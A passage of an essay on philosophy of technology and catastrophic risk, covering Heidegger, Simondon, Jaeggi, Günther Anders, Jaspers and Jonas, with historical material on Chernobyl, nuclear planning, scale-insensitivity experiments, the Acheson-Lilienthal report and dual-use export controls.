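Arendt had studied under Martin Heidegger, who presented his view of technology in four lectures in Bremen in December 1949 and published the best-known version as *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954). He began with two familiar definitions, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. He accepted both as correct but thought they encouraged people to see technology as neutral, which he considered the worst mistake they could make about it.

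Heidegger believed that the essence of technology is a way in which things appear to people, which he called enframing (*Gestell*). Under enframing, everything appears as stock that should be available on demand. Enframing is not itself a machine, and nobody chose it. A power station on the Rhine turns the river into a supply of water pressure, and Heidegger argued that even the landscape is now on call for the tourist industry. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works for an industry that demands cellulose for paper.

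The danger develops in stages. People who treat everything as stock end up treating one another as stock too. Meanwhile they imagine themselves lords of the earth, because wherever they look they find only things they have arranged. Finally, enframing hides the fact that it is only one way of seeing, so people have no reason to look for another. Heidegger wrote that enframing conceals revealing itself, the process by which anything comes to light.

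He therefore considered the threat to people's relation to truth a deeper danger than the bomb. He thought this threat had already reached them and would remain even if nobody ever used the bomb. In 1955 he told an audience in his home town of Messkirch that an uncanny change would come over the world precisely if the hydrogen bombs did not explode and humanity survived.

This ranking is hard to accept even on Heidegger's own terms. If everyone died, nobody would be left for anything to appear to, so extinction would include the loss he feared most. A defender could say he meant that enframing is the deeper cause, because people who see cities as stock are capable of building weapons to destroy them. But that is a historical claim, and people were destroying cities thousands of years before anyone saw a river as a power supply.

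His approach also makes it difficult to distinguish one evil from another. In one of the Bremen lectures, Heidegger said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers and the manufacture of hydrogen bombs. The remark is notorious, partly because he had been a member of the Nazi party. A theory of technology is also suspect if it implies that a tractor and an extermination camp are the same in the most important respect.

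In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger wrote that we remain "unfree and chained to technology" whether we affirm or deny it, and he did not advise people to reject machines. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) takes him to mean that people become free by learning to put technology aside at the right times, as when they leave their phones alone on a first date, but adds that it is debatable whether enframing still allows this. Heidegger hoped that art and reflection might prepare another way of seeing, but he did not think people could bring it about by deciding to. In this he resembles the French writer Jacques Ellul, who thought that technique had become autonomous.

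### Simondon and ignorance of machines

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon was more hopeful. In the introduction to *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he argued that alienation came from people's ignorance of machines, not from the machines themselves. Educated people valued works of art but saw technical objects either as useful matter or as robots with hostile intentions. Simondon compared this to xenophobia, because people feared the machine as a stranger without noticing the human thought in it. *Introduction to Simondon*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, reports that he regarded contemporary culture as a "system of defence against technics".

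Simondon also described alienation in factories. A craftsman carries his own tools and can feel how the work is going. In a factory the machine holds the tools, while the worker feeds it and clears up after it. Jean-Hugues Barthélémy (2012) explains in *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon* that workers who become mere auxiliaries of a machine have a lower position than people who carry tools. Simondon thought this "physical and mental" alienation was more fundamental than the private ownership that Marxists criticised, and that owners suffered from it too, because they knew the machine only as an investment. Barthélémy notes that the sociologist Georges Friedmann made a similar argument at about the same time and insisted that such alienation also existed in communist countries.

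Simondon thought the most advanced machines were those that left some of their operation open, so that they could respond to information from outside, rather than the most automatic ones. Such machines need people to interpret and coordinate them, much as an orchestra needs a conductor. He therefore saw education as the cure for alienation, and wanted schools to have workshops where pupils could learn how a machine works before thinking of it as a means to some task.

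Simondon comes closest of the four to Ogburn, since he thought that culture had fallen behind technology and could catch up with it. But technical understanding gave the physicists in Chicago no control over the bomb. Such understanding is also harder to achieve for larger machines. One person can understand an engine, but probably nobody understands every part of a modern airliner, so the engineers who build it have to trust one another's knowledge, however well educated they are.

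### A reactor operator in a public plant

Suppose a woman operates a nuclear reactor in a publicly owned power station. She understands the reactor thoroughly, from the behaviour of the neutrons to the pumps, and she likes her job.

Simondon would be the most likely to say that she is not alienated, provided she can use her understanding at work. If she may only watch the dials and follow someone else's checklist, he would still consider her an auxiliary of the machine, however well she understands it. Public ownership would help her, in his view, only if it gave her a chance to acquire and use technical knowledge.

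The operator can be alienated in Marx's sense even though no capitalist owns the plant. In the 1844 manuscripts, Marx objected to the French socialist Proudhon's proposal to make all wages equal, because society would then become an "abstract capitalist". He made a similar objection to what he called crude communism, which makes the community "the universal capitalist" and extends the condition of the worker to everyone. If a ministry hires the operator, tells her what to do and decides what the plant is for, she is still alienated. Her liking the job weakens only one part of Marx's case. She would cease to be alienated if she and her fellow citizens really governed the plant.

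But operators cannot take a vote while a reactor is overheating. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels acknowledged in the 1870s that factories, railways and ships need authority under any social system. A Marxist can reasonably reply that the workers under that authority could choose who holds it and how it is used. Ending alienation would then depend on well-designed institutions, though, and Marx wrote little about those.

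Arendt would call the operator alienated. She held that collective ownership is "a contradiction in terms", because a citizen's share of a national enterprise does not give her a place of her own in the world. The plant also produces waste that will outlast the institutions looking after it. The operator's understanding may be only know-how, but if she can explain to her neighbours what the plant does and what might go wrong, and they can discuss it and decide, know-how and thought have not become separated in this case.

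Heidegger would also call her alienated, or at least subject to enframing, regardless of who owns the plant or how well she understands it. He would say the same of the energy minister and the protester at the gate. She may have begun to escape enframing if she can leave the plant at the end of the day and see a river as something other than coolant, though nobody else could easily check whether she had.

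The Chernobyl plant, which the Soviet state owned, is a real case for comparison. On 26 April 1986 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods into the reactor. Because of their design, the rods increased the power in part of the core before they could reduce it. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but they had not corrected the fault, and the operating instructions did not warn of it. The operators had also broken rules that night, but they did not know that the shutdown system could make matters worse. Simondon's emphasis on understanding helps explain the accident, and so does Marx's question about who was in command, since the officials above the operators could leave the fault in place. World alienation and enframing do not help explain why this reactor exploded when most others did not. But Arendt's point about irreversibility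 describes the aftermath well, because people still cannot live normally in much of the surrounding area forty years later.

### Alienation without a human essence

The operator says she is content, but at least two of these philosophers would call her alienated. Critics of the concept find this suspicious. To be estranged from something, a person must in some sense belong with it, so a theory of alienation seems to need an account of what human beings really are. Daniel Weber (2014) writes that the concept has faced this objection since the French Marxist Louis Althusser and the structuralism of his time. Marx invited it by describing communism as "the real appropriation of the human essence by and for man" and taking free, conscious activity to be that essence. A monk who has vowed obedience might disagree that this is the human essence, and Marx did not explain why his own view should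 prevail.

The objection does not affect the four accounts equally. Heidegger said the danger threatened man's essence, but by this he meant an openness to the way things appear, not a list of traits. Arendt distinguished the human condition from human nature and thought people could change their condition, for instance by leaving the earth. But she also wrote of permanent human capacities, and *Self-Transcendence* points out that this lets people read her book as a general anthropology. The objection affects Simondon least, because he mainly needs machines to have a nature that people can know, and people can agree much more easily on how an engine works than on what a human life is for.

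The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi has tried to keep the concept of alienation without relying on the idea of a human essence. According to a review of her book *Entfremdung* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines alienation as "a relation of relationlessness". An alienated person has a relation to herself and to the world, but it is deficient because she has failed to make them her own. *Reconstructing alienation*, a review in the journal *Krisis*, connects this with positive freedom, which requires people to identify with their desires and actions and make them part of their lives.

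One of Jaeggi's examples is a young academic who takes his first job, marries and moves to the suburbs when a child is on the way. Each step made sense, but he comes to feel that his life is running by itself. Jaeggi locates the problem in how he relates to a life he has made, so she does not need to claim that his true self belongs in the city.

Jaeggi's definition suits technology well. It applies to the situation of the Franck committee, for example, without requiring a theory of what physicists are by nature.

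Asger Sørensen (2019), in *Alienation Reconsidered*, criticises the anti-essentialism of Jaeggi and of the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who takes a similar approach. It is doubtful whether Jaeggi's account is neutral, because she needs some standard for deciding when people have made a life their own, and hers comes from the modern ideal of self-determination. The monk, who has deliberately given up his own will, might still fail her test. But this ideal is a more modest assumption than Marx's, and most people who worry about losing control of technology already share it.

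A more practical problem is that Jaeggi's definition covers two kinds of failure and does not by itself indicate which remedy each needs. Some people do not try to make a thing their own. Others face a thing that nobody in their position could make their own, such as a missile force that may be launched on a few minutes' warning. Education might help in the first case, but the missile force would need a different design or different rules.

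### Which accounts bear on catastrophe

Heidegger's account is about meaning, so it is not evidence that technology will kill everyone. He said the danger would remain even if the bombs never went off. That danger might still count as an existential risk, but only if people could never escape from enframing, and Heidegger thought they might.

Marx's four aspects of alienation are about work, and a society could suffer from all of them for thousands of years without destroying itself. His idea of competition is more relevant to catastrophe. In *Capital* he described competition as a force that compels each capitalist from outside, whatever he might prefer. Similarly, in an arms race each government builds weapons it would rather not need because its rivals are building them. But the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs after it had abolished private capital, so private property cannot be a necessary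 cause of such races. The lack of a common authority above the rivals seems to be enough, as Wells and the Franck committee had thought.

Simondon's account is relevant to accidents, which people who understand a machine can often prevent, but not very relevant to deliberate destruction, because a government that launches its missiles may understand them perfectly well.

Most of Arendt's writing about the world and the earth also concerns meaning, but her argument about irreversible processes bears directly on catastrophe. Forgiveness and new laws can repair much of the harm people do to one another, but they cannot reverse a process already spreading through nature, so society might not be able to learn from some mistakes as it learned from factory accidents. Arendt did not show that any such process would be large enough to end humanity. Researchers have to determine that for each technology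 separately, by calculation and experiment, as physicists did when they worked out whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

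## Günther Anders on producing more than we can imagine

Physicists can calculate how many people a hydrogen bomb would kill, but Günther Anders doubted that they or anyone else could imagine so many deaths. He thought that human imagination had fallen behind human power, and that this made a catastrophe possible even among decent, competent people.

Anders, born Günther Stern in Breslau in 1902, studied under Heidegger and was married to Hannah Arendt when Hitler came to power. He fled to Paris and then to the United States, where he worked for a while in a Hollywood costume factory, as van Munster and Sylvest (2019) recount in *Appetite for destruction*. In a 1982 recollection quoted on the website Aphelis, Anders says that after hearing the radio report about Hiroshima, he was unable to write about the bombing for years. When he managed to in 1952 or 1953, he wrote little more than an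 admission that he could not imagine what "we" had made. A few days later it struck him that this inability was itself the danger, because it made another Hiroshima likely.

Anders developed the idea in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956). Against the Current (2026) reviews a new English translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*. English readers long had to rely on shorter pieces. The magazine *Dissent* published an extract from the book, *Reflections on the H Bomb*, in 1956, and *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) first appeared in a Frankfurt newspaper. According to Pollmann's *The Second Death*, a students' committee against nuclear armament invited Anders to Berlin in February 1959. He taught a two-day seminar there on the moral problems of the atomic age, and when the students asked him to leave them something to discuss, he gave them the "Theses for the Atomic Age". The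 theses appeared in English in 1962, and a Mexican journal has reissued them as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders 2019).

### A catastrophe without a villain

Anders starts from the claim that production has no fixed limit. For example, designers can add further stages of fuel to a hydrogen bomb, so in principle there is no largest bomb. Imagination and feeling do have limits. In the *Commandments*, Anders estimates that we can repent of one murder at best and perhaps imagine ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand people without any difficulty.

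These limits matter because feelings can stop people from doing harm. A man who thinks of killing his neighbour can picture the body and the widow, and the picture may stop him. Nobody can picture a hundred thousand bodies, so Anders concluded that people commit crimes on that scale more readily than small ones. In the *Commandments* he stated this as a rule: "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." In the *Theses* he called a stimulus "supraliminal" if it is too large to produce a reaction or set off any inhibition, in contrast to the "subliminal" stimuli of psychology, which are too weak for people to notice.

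In the *Reflections*, Anders argues that the division of labour also removes the person who might have felt something. A bomb's explosion results from so many small contributions, none of them decisive, that no one can count as the agent. Each specialist sees only his own task and performs it conscientiously, so Anders thinks that blaming him for lacking a conscience would be like calling a hand cowardly. In the Theses, he adds that people no longer regard what they do as action but as work, and think that no purpose, however evil, can taint a person who is only working. Pressing a button hardly feels even like work. Since attackers and victims would never see one another, he expected a nuclear war to involve less hatred than any war before it.

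A catastrophe can happen without anyone wanting it. The Franck committee had already described how rival governments could reach ruin by behaving normally, and Anders tried to explain why the people inside each government would not recoil. He used the term "Promethean gap", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, for the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel and answer for. He called the people of his own time "inverted utopians" because they could make things they could not imagine, whereas ordinary utopians imagine a world they cannot make.

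One step in this argument is weaker than it looks. If feeling has a ceiling, a man who can imagine ten deaths should be as horrified by a hundred thousand as by ten. To show that inhibition weakens as the deed grows, Anders also needs to claim that very large numbers produce no picture at all, and he does write that a city full of dead people "remains a mere word to us". If concern only levels off, people will care too little about a huge disaster for its size, but if it falls, they will care less about a huge disaster than about a small one.

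Anders also supposed that people's feelings had once matched their power to act. This is doubtful, since there is little sign that ancient kings who ordered massacres could picture the dead any better than a modern president can. The number of people whose reluctance could hinder a massacre may have changed more than anyone's ability to imagine it. A massacre by sword needed thousands of soldiers, each of whom saw the people he killed and might refuse, while a missile needs only a small crew far away.

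### Shame before machines

Promethean shame is easy to confuse with the Promethean gap, and Fuchs conflates them at one point in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. The shame is what people feel when they compare themselves with their products and find themselves inferior, whereas the gap is a failure to feel. In the first essay of his book, Anders recalls visiting an exhibition of machines in California with a friend, who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as though such clumsy organs did not belong among the machines. Anders, who writes of devices that are "shamingly perfect", thought his friend was ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured.

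The gap and the shame can occur separately. A bomber pilot may feel no inferiority to any machine and still have no idea what his bomb does on the ground, while a chess player may feel ashamed after losing to a computer and understand exactly what happened. The gap is directly relevant to catastrophe, but shame is relevant only if it leads people to hand decisions to machines they think more competent. Anders believed that this was already happening. In the *Reflections*, he complains that computers calculate profit and loss for their operators, who then treat the right course as "merely the correct chess move". He adds that nobody includes the world's continued existence in the calculation or dares to mistrust the result.

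### What experiments on scale have found

Anders's claims are hard to test, partly because he exaggerated on purpose. In the introduction to his book, he compares exaggeration to a microscope, which shows what the naked eye would miss. But a microscope has a known magnification, and Anders does not say how much he exaggerates. He also ran no experiments, so the evidence for his psychological claims has to come from other people.

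The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton came closest to Anders's subject. In 1962 he interviewed about seventy-five survivors of Hiroshima, and reported the results in *Death in Life* (1967). Many of them remembered seeing the dead and dying around them clearly and feeling nothing. Lifton called this psychic closing-off, or psychic numbing when it lasted, and later applied the idea to people who planned for nuclear war. The interviews are powerful testimony, but the memories were seventeen years old and Lifton had no comparison group. The survivors had also been overwhelmed by what was happening around them, and Lifton thought numbness protected them from going mad. A bomber crew that has seen nothing needs no such protection, so his findings only weakly support Anders's claim about the crew.

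In the best-known test of insensitivity to scale, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people in Atlanta shopping malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were dying. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered about a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds.

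Critics note that the respondents had also read that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population, so they may reasonably have considered all three losses minor. Exxon had paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it stood to gain if such surveys proved unreliable. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson listed about thirty other surveys in which people did offer more money for more of a good, though seldom in proportion.

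David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997) found a similar pattern when they asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. People seem to have thought about the share of lives saved, which made each life in the larger group worth about a tenth as much. They were reasoning badly with numbers rather than failing to picture the dead, so their mistake is not quite the one Anders described.

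Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) went further, claiming to have found that concern falls as the number of victims rises. In their experiments, people felt most compassion for a single child in need, and this compassion began to fade with a second child. Slovic had already used Lifton's phrase "psychic numbing" to explain why the public does so little about genocide.

A related finding is the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large anonymous group. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

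This result has not held up well. A meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 estimates of the effect and found a tiny average correlation of 0.05. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) then repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results. Their replication is not decisive, because their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas Small's participants gave away real money. But Maier and his colleagues suggested that people are better described as insensitive to the number of victims.

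The evidence therefore fits a levelling off of concern better than a decline. Anders's rule about boundless deeds is probably too strong, but he does not really need it, because reluctance that stays the same will not keep pace with weapons as they become more destructive.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are more relevant to the division of labour. Milgram told participants to give a man electric shocks, which were fake. When the man sat in another room, 26 of 40 participants went on to the highest voltage. When they had to press his hand onto the metal plate themselves, 12 of 40 went that far. When somebody else worked the switch and the participant only helped with another part of the procedure, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Many participants apparently suspected that the shocks were not real, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but Anders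 would have predicted the pattern. Because there was only one victim, whose harm was easy to imagine, the results suggest that distance and shared responsibility may weaken inhibition even when imagination does not fail.

### Generals, physicists and presidents

Apart from Milgram's, these experiments mostly asked ordinary people to give small sums to help strangers. A president deciding whether to start a war would be doing harm rather than withholding help, and he would have advisers and estimates. Each person in the bird study also saw only one number, while an official comparing two war plans sees the estimates for both, and hardly anyone who sees both thinks that 200,000 deaths are no worse than 2,000. Engineers learn to calculate because intuition fails with large quantities.

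On the other hand, high office does not seem to change people's psychology very much. Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected 162 comparisons of how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experimental treatments, and the two groups mostly responded alike. It would be surprising if leaders alone could feel the difference between one million deaths and ten million. We can only learn whether that affects their decisions by studying the decisions themselves.

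Some of the nuclear record fits Anders well. Fuchs quotes an interview in which Paul Tibbets, who flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima, said he "hadn't even come close" to imagining the effect. Tibbets also claimed never to have lost a night's sleep over it. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an adviser on American nuclear planning, saw an official estimate of how many people an attack would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Somebody had worked it out as part of an ordinary job and presented it as a simple graph, which rose from 275 million deaths at first to 325 million after six months.

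Yet the scale of the killing did trouble others in the same positions. On 10 August 1945 President Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another hundred thousand people was too horrible. In 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi advised the government against the hydrogen bomb because its destructiveness had no limit. When officers presented the American war plan in December 1960, David Shoup, the commandant of the Marines, objected that it would kill some 300 million Chinese even if China had stayed out of the war.

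For these men, larger numbers strengthened the inhibition. But Truman approved the hydrogen bomb anyway in January 1950, and the war plan came into force. He could still be horrified, as he could in 1945, but he worried more about what would happen if the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and the United States did not. The rivalry between states explains more in this case than a shortage of imagination does.

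Anders's account of the Holocaust faces a more serious difficulty. He argued that the Nazis could carry out mass extermination because it exceeded the moral imagination of the people who took part. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a battalion of middle-aged German policemen who shot about 1,500 Jews at the Polish village of Józefów on a single day in July 1942. Their commander had offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. The policemen stood next to their victims and did not need to imagine them. Many were distressed by what they saw, and more dropped out as the day went on, but most continued. It is therefore not obvious that imagining the victims of a missile would stop the crew from launching it.

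### The courage to be afraid

Anders's remedy is to enlarge the imagination. In the *Reflections*, he calls this the crucial task and recommends trying repeatedly to picture and feel what we are able to do. He compares these attempts to spiritual exercises. He admits that our emotional capacity might be fixed, but he thinks we can find out only by trying. In the *Commandments*, he adds that this work can never end. Even if governments destroyed every bomb, people would still know how to build one, so mankind would have to decide again every day not to use it.

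Anders also wanted people to examine their tools as strictly as their consciences. He adapted Kant's test for moral principles into a rule that people should have and use only things whose built-in principles they could adopt as their own. A high official in the atomic field who searched his heart would probably find nothing very wicked there, but if he asked what his weapons were designed to do, he would find indiscriminate destruction. This rule is more practical than the spiritual exercises because an official can follow it without special powers of imagination.

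There is little evidence that Anders's exercises work. Maier, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2023) tested something like a very small version of them by asking people how much they would give to help one person, then a few, and so on up to the whole group. In four experiments with about 2,000 participants, people did not offer more when the final group was larger. A few minutes of survey questions is hardly a serious attempt to transform oneself, but Anders gives no example of a longer attempt that worked.

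Pictures may do better. In a later preface that Fuchs quotes, Anders gave television some credit for ending the Vietnam War, because it had opened the eyes of millions of Americans, and he called such images "better than nothing". But the best-remembered photographs of that war show one person or a handful. They moved people by showing a number small enough to feel for, which avoids the gap between what we can produce and what we can imagine without closing it.

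Anders valued fear more than any other form of imagination. He said that his contemporaries were living in an age of inability to fear, not in an age of anxiety, as was commonly thought. One objection is that frightened people freeze. In 1956 Anders hardly treated this as a drawback, and wrote that our fear ought to paralyse us or keep us in continual alarm. By 1959 he had an answer. In the Theses, he asks for a fear that ignores ridicule, drives people into the streets rather than under their beds, and extends to everyone, including generations not yet born. He did not explain how someone who frightens his neighbours can be sure of producing that kind of fear.

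Some evidence supports him. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) reviewed 127 papers, with more than 27,000 participants, on messages meant to frighten people. On average, the messages modestly changed attitudes and behaviour, and they worked better when they also told people what to do. The reviewers found no circumstances in which they backfired. But much of this research concerns health, and a citizen frightened of nuclear war can do nothing to protect herself that compares with a smoker giving up cigarettes.

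Fear also doesn't settle which policy to adopt. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The peace movement also wanted to prevent nuclear war but thought the deterrent made that harder. By 1987 Anders had so little hope left in imagination that his own fear led him to contemplate violence against the people in command of nuclear weapons, which van Munster and Sylvest call a severe intellectual, moral and political failure.

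### Who "we" are

Anders repeatedly writes that we cannot imagine what we have made, though most people have never made a bomb. In the *Commandments*, he includes leaders in this "we" and says that their incompetence "is certainly not their fault". This would sound to the victims of a nuclear war like an excuse for the people who ordered it.

In a passage of his 1956 book that the editors of the Spanish Theses quote, Anders calls it absurd to claim that most people wanted, planned or built the bomb. He describes the phrase "suicide of humanity" as an excellent alibi for the people who control the bomb, because it makes everyone a potential accomplice and nobody guilty. Yet in the Theses he himself warns citizens who leave the matter to experts that they risk "collective suicide". He thought the real question of guilt was only beginning, now that people knew what the bomb meant, and that it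 would concern those who failed to warn others as well as the possible murderers.

The sensible reading is that everyone shares the limits of imagination but only a few people have control. Anders reasoned this way about Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Europe's Jews. In a letter to Eichmann's son, which Fuchs discusses, Anders refused to count Eichmann among the millions of workers whose narrow tasks had really made them unable to picture the final result. That fits the record, since Eichmann had visited killing sites and described them at his trial. But Anders then has to give up the claim that no one can be regarded as the agent. People can be at fault for a catastrophe that nobody wanted, much as a drunk driver is at fault for a crash he did not want.

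Anders found a happier example in Claude Eatherly, who flew the weather plane ahead of the Hiroshima mission and signalled that the bombing could go ahead. Eatherly later spoke of terrible guilt, and the two men exchanged letters from 1959. Bauer, who has examined how far the case can be generalised, takes its central idea to be that a man can become guiltless and guilty at once by doing a routine job. The journalist William Bradford Huie disputed much of Eatherly's story in 1964, but if it is broadly true, it poses a problem for the theory. Tibbets had a larger part in the attack and slept well. Both men worked within the same division of labour and neither could picture a hundred thousand deaths, so something other than the Promethean gap must explain the difference between them.

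### Jaspers and the competence of leaders

In a 1958 book on the atom bomb and the future of mankind, the philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that the free world faced two threats, extinction and totalitarian rule. He thought it might be right to risk extinction to prevent totalitarian rule, because he doubted that life without any freedom was worth living. In the Theses, Anders accuses him of supposing that political and military leaders could grasp the danger better than ordinary people. This is a little unfair, as Jaspers also wanted a moral change in ordinary citizens.

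Anders made several replies to the case for threatening total destruction. He pointed out that the United States was in no danger of totalitarian rule when it dropped the bomb on Japan. He also said the argument dated from the years when only the Americans had the bomb, and had become suicidal now that both sides did. To him, threatening the whole world with annihilation was itself totalitarian, since it turned the planet into a concentration camp with no way out. His best point was that totalitarian regimes can change, while a nuclear war would rule out any change. The Soviet Union did change, and it dissolved in 1991. A follower of Jaspers could answer that this happened while the West was deterring it, but the episode still shows that tyranny, unlike extinction, need not be permanent.

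Anders also complained about experts. In April 1957 eighteen leading West German physicists publicly opposed nuclear weapons for their country's army, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told them that they were not competent to judge. Anders replied that nothing could be more public than the survival of the public, so citizens who discussed it were minding their own business. This is a convincing argument about who has a right to speak. But in the *Commandments* he also insists that all human beings are equally incompetent in the matter, and the eighteen physicists are evidence against that. People may be equally unable to imagine a nuclear war, but the physicists knew that a "tactical" bomb could do what the Hiroshima bomb had done, while Adenauer had compared such weapons to a further development of artillery.

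### Jonas and the worse forecast

Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders since their student days, turned the exercise Anders had recommended into a duty. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that people who wield modern technology must try to imagine its distant effects and let what they imagine move them. He called this a heuristics of fear, because people often discover what they value only when they see it threatened. Anders had worried that people would know the consequences of their technology without feeling them. Jonas thought the main problem was that foresight lagged behind power, so that people would often be unaware of the consequences.

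Jonas therefore needed a rule for deciding in ignorance, and he proposed that when forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the bad one. Part of his reasoning was that evolution works in small steps and can tolerate many errors, while technology takes large steps that are hard to reverse. New developments also gather momentum, so the time to be careful is at the beginning. His main reason was that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, however good the odds or the prize, even though a man may gamble with his own money and sometimes with his own life. This rules out Jaspers's wager. It would also rule out a technology that was very likely to abolish disease but had some real chance of ending the species.

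The rule is hard to apply when both options come with a catastrophic forecast. Someone can predict that keeping nuclear weapons will end in extinction, and someone else that giving them up will invite an attack that also ends in extinction. Jonas meant the rule only for threats to humanity as a whole, but he left it unclear how credible a forecast has to be before it counts. If even an implausible forecast counts, the rule forbids both keeping the weapons and giving them up.

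Such a rule also needs someone to enforce it against people who would rather have the benefits now. Jonas doubted that democracies could do this, and he considered whether a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny might do better. Anders could not have agreed, since he denied that any group could claim a monopoly of competence over actions that might end the world.

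## Dual use: what the term covers and where it fails

Jonas's rule is hard to apply when the same technology is both dangerous and useful. In early 1946, five consultants to the American State Department spent just under two months studying whether the useful applications of atomic energy could be separated from the dangerous ones. They included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that power stations and bombs require much of the same work. Both start from uranium ore, a plant that enriches uranium can supply either, and every uranium reactor produces some plutonium.

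### Why the consultants wanted an owner

The consultants' work is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee above them. The Franck committee had suggested rationing uranium or tracking every pound of it. The consultants doubted that inspectors could enforce either while each nation ran its own plants. A lawful plant and an unlawful one would look alike until quite late, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended. They would also need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, and few people with that knowledge want to spend their careers policing others. Each government would have a reason to build more plants in case its rivals were cheating.

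So the consultants proposed an international authority that would control the uranium mines and run the plants that made material for bombs. Nations could still do work that the consultants considered safe, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes. An inspector who found an enrichment plant outside the authority's control would not need to establish its purpose, because only the authority could lawfully have one.

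The consultants also counted as safe some power reactors that ran on denatured fuel, the diluted material that the Franck committee had mentioned. The public overestimated how much protection denaturing gave, and in April a group of Manhattan Project scientists issued a clarification, which appears with the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They thought a country would need one to three years to build a plant that could reverse the denaturing and to make a significant number of bombs. But they would not promise even one year without assurance that no such plant already existed.

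*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that the American monopoly was bound to end and that its plan would only hasten this. This was its answer to the obvious objection in Washington that the United States would be giving away its lead. The monopoly ended three years after the report, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties for violators that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy the existing ones. The Americans insisted on keeping their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet government refused to accept controls on those terms. A United Nations commission endorsed the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union blocked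 it in the Security Council.

The world ended up with roughly the arrangement the consultants had thought unworkable, in which nations own the plants and an international agency inspects them. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the explosion peaceful. Yet about thirty countries now run nuclear power stations, and only nine states have the bomb. The consultants were right about the materials but too pessimistic about governments, most of which developed much of the technology that power and weapons share but did not build a bomb.

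### From the customs office to the laboratory

Things with two uses are much older than atomic energy. A volume from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites imperial China, where the chemistry of fireworks had also produced "fire arrows" by the tenth century. The term "dual use" came later, and trade officials seem to have made it common. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee called CoCom to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes the committee's three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and "dual-use items", and reports that the last accounted for most of its business. The term must therefore be older than 1982, although Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, traced it only to a 1993 report for Congress.

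In export law, a dual-use item was a civilian product that an army could also use. Kanetake points out in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* that a golf club can serve as a bludgeon, but customs officers are concerned with products such as sodium fluoride, which goes into toothpaste and can also help to make nerve gas. Germany granted 98 licences for exports of dual-use chemicals to Syria between 1998 and 2011, and Britain approved a sale in January 2012. When sarin killed civilians near Damascus in August 2013, newspapers criticised both governments, though no credible evidence connected the exports with the attack.

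Governments usually tightened these controls after something had gone wrong. India's test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war led to a similar group for chemicals. After the Gulf War of 1991, it emerged that Western companies had sold Iraq much of what its secret nuclear programme needed. This delay is cultural lag in Ogburn's sense, and officials could learn from each failure because the world had survived it.

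People also use the term in the opposite direction, for techniques that armed forces developed first and companies later adapted for sale, as Knight does in *Dual Use Technology*. The internet is an example, since one source of its method for sending data was a plan for military communications that could survive a nuclear war. By the 1990s, technology was moving mostly from commercial to military use. Wallerstein (1994), in *Conceptual Approaches to the Problem of Dual-Use Technologies*, wrote that a growing share of new military technology had come from commercial work since the early 1970s. As a result, officials who fund research see dual use as a way to save money, while those who control exports see it as a danger.

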